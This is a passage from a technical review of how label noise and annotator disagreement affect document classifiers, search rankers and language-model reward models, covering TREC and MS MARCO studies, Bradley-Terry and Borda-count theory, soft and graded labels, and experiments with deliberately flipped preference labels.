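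The error rates from eBay's correction method help to explain the difference. Let p be the probability that the authority would accept a document with certain features, and let a and b be the rates at which another assessor correctly accepts and rejects documents, by the authority's standard. A classifier trained on the other assessor's labels then learns the q of that method, which one can rearrange as

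$$q = (a+b-1)\,p + (1-b)$$

As long as a + b is greater than 1, q rises whenever p rises, so both probabilities put the documents in the same order. But the values change, and a cut-off depends on the values. Here is an example with a strict assessor (a = 0.5, b = 1) and a liberal one (a = 0.95, b = 0.6):

| Document | Authority's labels | Strict assessor's labels | Liberal assessor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
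| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier trained on the authority's labels accepts two documents, the one trained on the strict assessor's labels accepts none, and the one trained on the liberal assessor's labels accepts three. All three classifiers rank the documents in the same order.

An assessor's strictness can also depend on which other documents are in the review set. In Roegiest and Cormack's *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (2016), assessors accepted 54% of a group of documents when the rest of the set was chosen at random or because the classifier's predictions were uncertain. They accepted only 42% of the same documents when the rest were those the classifier ranked most relevant. A cut-off learned from such labels therefore partly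 reflects how the review set was chosen. The topic authority could probably correct the cut-off by labelling a modest random sample, which is much less work than labelling all the training data.

A ranking is harder to correct. The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every kind of document. Suppose the other assessor recognises 90% of relevant emails but only 40% of relevant spreadsheets, and never accepts anything irrelevant. A spreadsheet with a 0.8 probability of being relevant then has a 0.32 probability of being labelled relevant, while an email with a 0.5 probability of being relevant has a 0.45 probability of being labelled relevant, so the email ranks higher. This is also directional error, so more labels from the same assessor would not help. Even where the rates are equal, the factor a + b − 1 shrinks the differences between documents, so the classifier needs more labels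 to detect them. Either effect could explain the extra 25% of reading.

A ranker that learned one assessor's judgments perfectly would still score lower against another's. Metrikov, Pavlu and Aslam (2012) studied how disagreement affects ranking performance, and the ten-document example from the beginning illustrates the effect. A ranker that returns exactly the four documents assessor A accepted (1, 3, 5 and 8, in that order) has an average precision of 1.00 by A's judgments and 0.55 by assessor B's.

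### Does poor training data matter?

Some researchers think that the danger of training on the wrong person's labels is exaggerated. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, tested this with the judgments Voorhees had collected for TREC-4. A classifier repeatedly chose documents, received a new assessor's judgments of them and updated its ranking. Cormack and Grossman then scored the results by the topic authors' judgments. They ran this for 49 topics with each of the two new assessors, and the averages were as follows:

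| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor reads the whole collection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| Everything the classifier put forward | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
| Only what the assessor accepted from it | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second assessor settling disputes between assessor and classifier | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

On Topic 239, one assessor would have found 34% of the relevant documents by reading everything, and the other would have found 59%. Yet the two rankings trained on their labels found relevant documents at nearly the same rate. Cormack and Grossman conclude that inferior feedback hardly affects the system, and they reject the saying "garbage in, garbage out".

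The results fit those of Webber and Pickens better than this suggests. The classifier returned almost 23,000 documents per topic, of which 6% were relevant. With a list that long, a ranking can be noticeably less efficient and still reach a recall of 0.94. Cormack and Grossman also had no classifier trained on the topic authors' labels for comparison. They reasonably wanted the training labels to be independent of the scoring labels, but this meant they could not measure how much the change of assessor hurt performance.

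Their table shows that most of the loss occurred when the assessors made the final decision on each document. Recall fell from 0.94 to 0.55 at that step because the assessors rejected many documents that the topic authors had accepted. The assessors' judgments were good enough to train a ranking but worked much less well as final decisions.

Two smaller studies also found modest effects. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani used 500 Italian mammography reports in which two equally expert radiologists had marked passages on nine subjects, such as follow-up treatment. The radiologists disagreed substantially. One marked about a third more words overall, and more than five times as many on the outcomes of surgery. But systems trained on one radiologist's labels and tested on the other's did not always do significantly worse than systems trained and tested on the same radiologist's labels.

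The radiologists were equally expert, so any loss came from a mismatch between them rather than from poor labelling by either one. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani point out that a learning algorithm learns the style of the person who labelled its training data, so it does better when that person also labels the test data. Some of the loss in Webber and Pickens's experiment may have the same cause. That loss still matters in a lawsuit, because the classifier has to match the topic authority's style.

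Vinjumur (2015), in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, trained classifiers to find emails protected by attorney-client privilege, some on the topic authority's labels for 279 emails with their attachments and others on ordinary assessors' labels for the same emails. Tested against the topic authority's labels, the two sets of classifiers did about equally well. Training on ordinary assessors' labels for a different set of emails worked better than either. The first 279 emails were mostly disputed cases, so they were not typical of the collection. The choice of examples mattered more than the labeller's expertise, though a test of only 252 emails could easily miss a moderate difference.

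*Less Is More* (2013), a lawyer's blog post from e-Discovery Team, is sceptical of such findings. In it, Webber explains that quite a few mistakes may not matter much, depending on which documents the trainer mislabels. This seems the best interpretation of all four experiments. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken what a ranker learns, while consistent mistakes about one kind of document cause it to learn the wrong order.

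### More documents or more labels per document

Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many documents once and labelling fewer documents several times. Suppose a classifier has to learn how often emails that mention shredding are relevant. Half of them are, and each label is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. With 3,000 labels, one can label 3,000 emails once or 1,000 emails three times. If each email is labelled three times, the majority label is wrong 21.6% of the time.

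After correction for the known error rates, the estimate from 3,000 emails with single labels has a typical error of 2.3 percentage points, and the estimate from 1,000 emails with majority labels has 2.8. Majority labels are more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having a third as many emails. In this calculation, single labels give the more accurate estimate at any error rate, provided that new emails cost nothing.

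If each new email costs something to find or prepare, three labels can be the better choice. The last column gives the cost per email above which they win:

| Single labels wrong | Majority of three wrong | Break-even cost of a new email, in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.7 |

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied the same choice in 2008 and also found that neither option is always better. Repeated labels helped most when single labels were noisy and new items were costly. They could also help when items were cheap, probably because real learning algorithms sometimes fit individual wrong labels, whereas this calculation averages over them. Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labeling worked better still when the extra labels went to the items whose labels were most uncertain.

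The choice between single and repeated labels also depends on what the classifier is for. If an email has a true probability of 0.90 of being relevant, a classifier trained on single labels that are wrong 30% of the time will give it 0.66, and one trained on the majority's labels will give it 0.73. Repeated labels therefore help when emails are classified by a probability cut-off, even when they do little to improve the ranking.

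Taking the majority's answer also discards information. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani cite a 2008 study by Haddow and Alex in which two people labelled the same biomedical texts. Training on both versions at once gave better results than reconciling them or using only one. *A Modification of LambdaMART to Handle Noisy Crowdsourced Assessments* (2013) applies a similar idea to ranking. LambdaMART learns from pairs of documents, and the modified version accepts a probability that one document is better than the other instead of requiring a definite winner. Preference labels from several annotators could be used in the same way.

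### MS MARCO

MS MARCO, a collection that Microsoft built from Bing queries, has 8.8 million passages and more than 500,000 training queries, most with only one passage marked as relevant. Bing supplied ten candidate passages per query, and assessors marked one that contained an answer but were not asked to find every answer or the best one.

Rankers have learned well from these labels. For each query, the leaderboard scores a ranker by 1 divided by the rank of the marked passage, as TREC-8 did for question answering, and gives zero if the passage ranks below tenth. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average score on the public development queries rose from 0.165 for a traditional method in 2018 to 0.426 for RocketQA, a neural system, in 2020.

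Arabzadeh and colleagues noticed that their own ranker's first result often looked better than the marked passage. For a query about the steps of a waltz, the marked passage referred to a missing diagram and covered only the leader's steps, while the ranker's passage described the basic step in full. The ranker's first result differed from the marked passage on 5,112 of the 6,980 development queries. Crowd workers compared each pair without knowing which was which, and preferred the ranker's passage 58.6% of the time.

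The true share may be higher, because crowd workers make mistakes. When the ranker had put the marked passage first, workers preferred it to the ranker's second choice only 65.7% of the time. If the other 34.3% of answers were all mistakes, and workers were equally unreliable on the main comparison, the ranker's passage was really better about 77% of the time. Either way, the ranker had become better than the labels it was trained on, at least at choosing the first result.

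The same labels were much less useful for comparing the best rankers. Arabzadeh and colleagues took 500 queries, collected the first results of 12 leading runs along with the marked passage, and had workers compare them in pairs. The winner for each query became the new correct answer. When they rescored 16 runs against these answers, tau with the original order was 0.65. Among the original top ten runs, 19 of the 45 pairs changed order, a tau of only 0.16. The original leader fell to seventh place.

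Chance could explain many of these swaps. It moves a run's score on 500 queries by about 0.02, and several of the top runs were closer together than that. But it can hardly explain why the original leader ended up 0.076 behind the new one. The original order was also stable, since the 500 queries ranked all 16 runs exactly as the leaderboard's private test queries did. Over that many queries, random variation in who marked which passage had largely averaged out, which probably left a consistent difference between the passages the original assessors marked and the passages people prefer in a direct comparison.

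Craswell and colleagues, whom Arabzadeh and colleagues quote, had described how a ranker might learn quirks of the MS MARCO labelling that real users don't share, and so lose its advantage under a slightly different judging scheme. The original leader fits that description. It was the best of the 16 runs at finding the marked passages, but when its first result differed from the marked passage, workers preferred its result only 49.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the run in second place.

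The sparse labels are good enough for training because they only need to separate good passages from bad ones. An untrained ranker has to learn what distinguishes a passage that answers a question from the millions that don't, and nearly every marked passage is a useful example. Two leading rankers both put a good answer first most of the time, so their scores depend on which of several good answers an assessor happened to mark, and the labels don't show which of those answers is best.

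Missing labels also affect training, however. RocketQA examined highly ranked passages that nobody had marked and found that 70% were relevant. A ranker trained to rank these relevant passages low learns something false, so RocketQA changed its training to make such examples less likely. Arabzadeh and colleagues credit part of RocketQA's success to this change.

MS MARCO shows that a model can learn from one imperfect label per item and do better than the labels, which is encouraging for reward models. But the ranker only had to choose among existing passages, while a reward model has to score new answers from a policy that is being trained to increase those scores.

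## Reward models trained on labels from annotators who disagree

Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers choose the same one a little under three-quarters of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators whose choices were used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on preference labels. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports 72.1%, with a kappa of 0.42. Because the tasks differed, the similar figures don't prove that agreement has stayed the same, but they do show that disagreement is still common.

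Annotators sometimes disagree about whether either answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

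How many labels a reward model can match depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, which an agreement rate doesn't show. An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that every pair has a better answer and each annotator misses it 16% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match 84% of the labels. The same rate could also mean that annotators all agree on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and then no model could match more than 73% of the labels.

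### Testing on other annotators

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the closest early equivalent of replacing the assessor in information retrieval. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the annotators shared.

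But the annotators had a lot in common. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also had the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Harter's objection therefore applies here too, since the test could not reveal a bias that all five groups shared.

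Later tests use more varied people. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on data from 1,113 of them, and it predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. This is well below InstructGPT's 69.6%, but the prompts and models also differed, so the greater variety of people may explain only part of the gap.

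Researchers who build personalised reward models now commonly split their data into seen and unseen users. *LoRe* (2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) both split PRISM this way. In *LoRe*, one existing method did well on the 643 seen users and much worse on the 643 unseen ones. These tests are easier than InstructGPT's in one respect, because the model gets a few labels from each new user before predicting the rest.

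In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the annotators changes the finished language model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then used DPO to tune separate models on different groups' ratings. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than models tuned on men's.

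Raj found that demographics explained very little. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with how participants used the rating scale, and it accounted for under 2% of the variation. This is compatible with the result from Ali and colleagues, who chose prompts on which men and women were likely to differ and still found a great deal of disagreement within each group (alphas of 0.33 to 0.44). So recruiting a balanced panel addresses only a small part of the differences between people.

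### What random flips do

Suppose a careful annotator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share e of the labels, the flip rate, then point the wrong way at random. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, or preferred B and it did:

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.25, q is 0.65. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

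$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as e is below one half, q is above one half whenever p is. This is the eBay correction formula again, with the same error rate in both directions. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough of these labels still gives A the higher score, but by a smaller margin:

| Flip rate | Labels for A | Score margin | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
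|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 5.7 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38.5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column shows how many labels the developer needs to be equally sure that A is ahead. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the order stays the same, but they need almost six times as many labels.

Large margins shrink the most. If 99% of careful annotators prefer an answer, its margin should be 4.60, but with a flip rate of 0.25 it falls to 1.07. The 99% preference then looks only moderately stronger than an 80% one. This doesn't affect which answer ranks higher, but it matters in policy training, where the size of the reward is balanced against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

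All of this assumes that flips have nothing to do with what the answers say. Suppose that in one pair out of ten the better answer is hesitant and the worse one sounds confident, and that 60% of the labels on these pairs flip. If 21% flip on the others, the overall flip rate is still about 25%. But on the pairs with a confident wrong answer, q is (1 − 1.2) × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.44, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. The overall flip rate therefore says little about whether a reward model is safe to use. (Researchers have also flipped labels on purpose to see what happens.)

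### A minority with more at stake

A preference label records which answer an annotator prefers but not how much it matters to them, so a reward model can score the worse answer higher even when every label is correct. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A by 1 unit of benefit and 45% prefer B by 10 units. If everyone reports their preference correctly, 55% of the labels favour A, and the reward model scores A higher. Yet B is better on average, by 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95 units.

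Inconsistency can help the minority here. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their slight preferences less reliably than their strong ones. If a person's two choices are independent, the repeat rates imply that people pick their usual side about 71% of the time when the preference is slight and 85% when it is strong. At those rates, 54% of the labels in the example would favour B. But this result depends on the sizes of the groups. If 65% of annotators preferred A instead of 55%, most labels would favour A again, although B would still be better on average by 2.85 units.

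Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

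### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on labels from annotators who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if the answer wins less often, so it settles when each answer's predicted average win rate matches the actual one. When answers are compared against the same set of rivals, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates. Randomly flipping labels with probability e changes every win rate w to (1 − 2e)w + e, which leaves the order unchanged as long as e is below 1/2.

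With two answers, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With more, the result can depend on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose the 55% rank three answers A, B, C and the 45% rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats B and C in direct comparisons, but B gets the highest score. Adding C to the comparisons moves B ahead of A, even though everyone prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head comparison.

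The Borda count does produce the same order as average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. This condition roughly holds for annotators who share a standard and apply it imprecisely, but not for the Pell Grant example, where the variation is far larger for one answer than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data, so a better training formula can't fix this.

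The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the model can give any answer any score. Neither is true of a real reward model, which is trained on a few answers per prompt and has to generalise. So the Borda result explains what training aims at, but a developer can't use it to predict the ranking a particular dataset will produce.

### Why annotators disagree

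Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to study whether real disagreement is closer to random flips or to hidden groups. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs in which no annotator had more than a slight preference. They strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively.

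The researchers then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
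| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators were divided over which answer they preferred. Other prompts had two reasonable readings, as the dysarthria query in DL'19 did. Given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database server and the other printed a command prompt.

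Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table supports this, but not conclusively. When three of the researchers separately assigned causes to new pairs, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). Disagreement about length also isn't always a matter of taste, since one annotator may want the detail while another may assume that a long answer is good without checking it.

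The scores from standard reward models reflect little of this disagreement. If they did reflect it, two answers that divided annotators would get similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between scores identifies the pairs on which people strongly disagree. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. Guessing gets 0.5, and Bradley-Terry models got 0.44 to 0.49, so their score gaps were no use for finding divided pairs.

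Judge models have the same problem. One picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model, the researchers also found 21 prompts where people would probably be divided over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. That consistent preference is a directional error, even though either choice may be reasonable in a single case.

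### Majority labels and soft labels

When developers keep only the majority's choice, a 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote. The simplest alternative is a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who preferred each answer. If three of five chose A, the reward model's target probability for A is 0.6 instead of 1.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared both with two kinds of model that also predict a spread of opinion. The table shows how often each gave the better answer a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after training on two different datasets:

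| Training method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Spread, from preference labels only | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Spread, with extra labels from a judge model | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Neither majority labels nor soft labels are clearly better here. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, soft labels gave slightly higher scores with both datasets (59.3% against 57.1%, and 60.9% against 60.3%).

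Ali and colleagues found a larger benefit from keeping every rating, which reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. However, each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all also gave the model more training examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

A more basic limitation of soft labels is that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by reducing the margin. It learns the same small margin from people who can barely tell two answers apart as from two groups with strong opposite views. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on every MultiPref label separately, which amounts to using soft labels. Its average confidence in the answer it scored higher fell from 0.66 to 0.58 where most annotators had called a tie, but it also fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where they had agreed on a winner, so the model became less confident in general without getting better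 at identifying the pairs that divided annotators.

### Graded labels

Some datasets ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is, which addresses the example of the minority with more at stake. If the 55% mark A as slightly better (one grade) and the 45% mark B as significantly better (three grades), the average favours B by 0.8 of a grade.

Developers have mostly built these grades into the Bradley-Terry loss with numbers they chose themselves. Llama 2's team, for example, tried requiring a score gap of 3 for "significantly better" and 2 for "better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had the model learn the boundaries between grades. If the difference between two answers' scores falls between one pair of boundaries, the model predicts "slightly better"; if it falls between the next pair, the model predicts "better", and so on. Training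 adjusts the scores and boundaries together.

On RewardBench, this model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The average gap between the scores in the wrongly ranked pairs was 0.5 for this model and 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. The drop in errors is good evidence that grades contain useful information. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because the two methods may produce scores on different scales.

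The new method's advantage over older ways of using grades is less clear. Its best version had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark. Its gain over plain Bradley-Terry seems to come largely from having grades, and less from how it uses them.

Grades also rely on people meaning the same thing by "significantly better", and Raj's results suggest they don't. On PRISM's 100-point scale, some participants used a wide range of scores and others a narrow one. Adjusting for each person's habits reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%. But the adjustment only stretches and shifts the scores, so it almost never changes which of two answers the model ranks higher for a given person. It makes different people's ratings easier to compare but leaves real differences in preference unchanged.

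### Models that predict a spread

A reward model can also give each answer two numbers, an average score and a measure of how much people differ about it. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is the average score, s is the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s.

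They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Half of its labels say which answer is more helpful and half say which is less harmful, but a model trained on the combined data isn't told which is which. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into harmful behaviour:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
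|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, with a spread, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show a variant that predicts a probability for each of several score levels. "Scored cautiously" means judging an answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores instead of the average. An answer that is helpful but harmful then scores badly, because some of the labels would count strongly against it. Predicting a spread of scores did nothing by itself to prevent jailbreaks. The whole benefit came from scoring cautiously, which avoids divisive answers. Avoiding them is sensible for dangerous requests, but the same rule would also penalise the Pell Grant advice.

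Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on all the annotators' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their models chose the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary reward models, at 66% to 68%, and were better at finding pairs that strongly divided annotators, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65. That is better than guessing, but a developer who used these models to filter training data would still miss many divisive pairs and remove many good ones.

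One difficulty is that preference labels don't contain enough information to determine the average and spread of each answer's reward. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices the same. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, the model has to work out two averages and two spreads from a single probability.

Their solution is to add a rough quality label for each answer, recording whether the answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. These two facts determine an answer's average and spread. This method, in the last row of their table, clearly had the best results on RewardBench. However, the extra labels came from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the methods it was compared with didn't have them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information about answer quality in DeepSeek's labels rather than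 from modelling disagreement.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies, and measured the policies' quality with a stronger reward model. Quality soon fell with majority labels or with a spread learned from preference labels only, but stayed high with the extra labels. The methods' results had differed much less when the reward models were only used to pick the best of several finished answers.

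### Noise to remove or information to keep

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, treat disagreement mainly as error. They blame tired annotators, careless crowd workers and unreliable judge models, and warn that a reward model memorises the mistakes. Their method compares each label with the labels of similar answers and ignores the worst-fitting ones, up to a set share of the total. It should work well against careless clicking. But a label that reflects a minority's considered opinion also conflicts with the labels of similar answers, so the method could easily ignore that too.

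To show the size of the problem, they used a program to look for mistaken labels in several datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% of those in SHP, another large preference dataset. These can't be rates of random error. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF had been flipped at random, no model could match more than 61% of them, yet the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on its helpfulness labels matched 72.6% of those in the test set. The program was probably flagging more than random errors, such as labels that put harmlessness first when similar ones put helpfulness first.

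Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to treat disagreement between annotators depends on the task. Disagreement is noise when there is one correct answer, as when annotators count how often a name appears in a document. But when they have to draw on their own beliefs, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist, their disagreement is information about the population.

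They also warn against forcing annotators to agree. Researchers who wanted consistent ratings of violence on television wrote such strict rules that the annotators agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

Whether an annotator's choice counts as an error also depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to learn. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of OpenAI's researchers. On that view an annotator is like the junior attorney in a document review, and a choice the researchers would not have made is an error, even if it is sincere. A developer who wants to serve the public has less reason to dismiss that choice.

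Most preference data contains both noise and real disagreement, and one label per person can't separate them. Asking annotators to repeat some comparisons would help, much as duplicate documents did for TREC's assessors. If people reverse their own choices, that part of the disagreement is noise rather than a difference in values. If they keep choosing against the majority, they probably hold a different view. They could still be wrong, because an annotator who always believes the more confident answer will also be very consistent.

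## Corrupting preference labels on purpose and optimising against the result

In ordinary preference data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so it is hard to measure the harm from wrong labels. Researchers therefore start with labels they trust, reverse a known share of them and train on the result.

### Three kinds of noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early controlled test on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained a large reward model on human preference labels and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs by the large model's scores, corrupted some of the labels in one of three ways, and trained the small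 model on them with DPO:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise makes a flip likelier the closer the two scores are.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before the comparison, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the large model scored the trained policy's answer above the untrained one's. At the same flip rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm. When the flip rate was below 0.3, raising it by 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 0.45, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but at 0.5 it made the policy slightly worse.

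The abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper gives only the figure from the steep part of the curve. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats it without the context, citing Gao and colleagues as reporting that 10% more flips can reduce performance by 30%. A drop that large occurs only when wrong labels are nearly as common as right ones. Most of the error rates that Gao and colleagues collected from earlier work are between 20% and 37%, below the range where the curve is steep.

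The curve steepens because training depends on the surplus of right labels over wrong ones, which is 1 − 2e at a flip rate of e. Going from 20% to 30% flips cuts the surplus from 0.6 to 0.4, a loss of one third. Going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 0.2. Afsharrad and colleagues also found moderate damage at realistic rates. They replaced half of their training labels with arbitrary ones, which made roughly a quarter of all labels wrong, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

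Gao and colleagues reduced the harm from stochastic and Gaussian noise by dropping pairs with similar scores. But they measured similarity with the same large model that defined the truth, and a developer has no such model. Their comparison also covers only random disagreement, because none of the three noise types favours a particular kind of answer.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If flips are random and the developer knows how common they are, training can correct for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss with

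$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

where the first loss takes the label as given and the second takes it the other way round. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the loss for the true order gets a weight of 1 − e. With probability e the label is wrong, and the true order gets a weight of −e. On average its weight is (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e, and the denominator turns that into 1. The weights on the false order, −e(1 − e) and e(1 − e), cancel. So on average the policy trains on the loss it would have had with clean labels.

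Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for n labels and d adjustable parameters. With 40% flips, this bound is five times as large as with clean labels, and it takes 25 times as many labels to bring it back down. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and requires the starting model's answers to include enough variety.

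They tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The flips did more damage with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, where the average fell to 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected one. They had removed pairs of nearly equal quality, so the task was easier than most.

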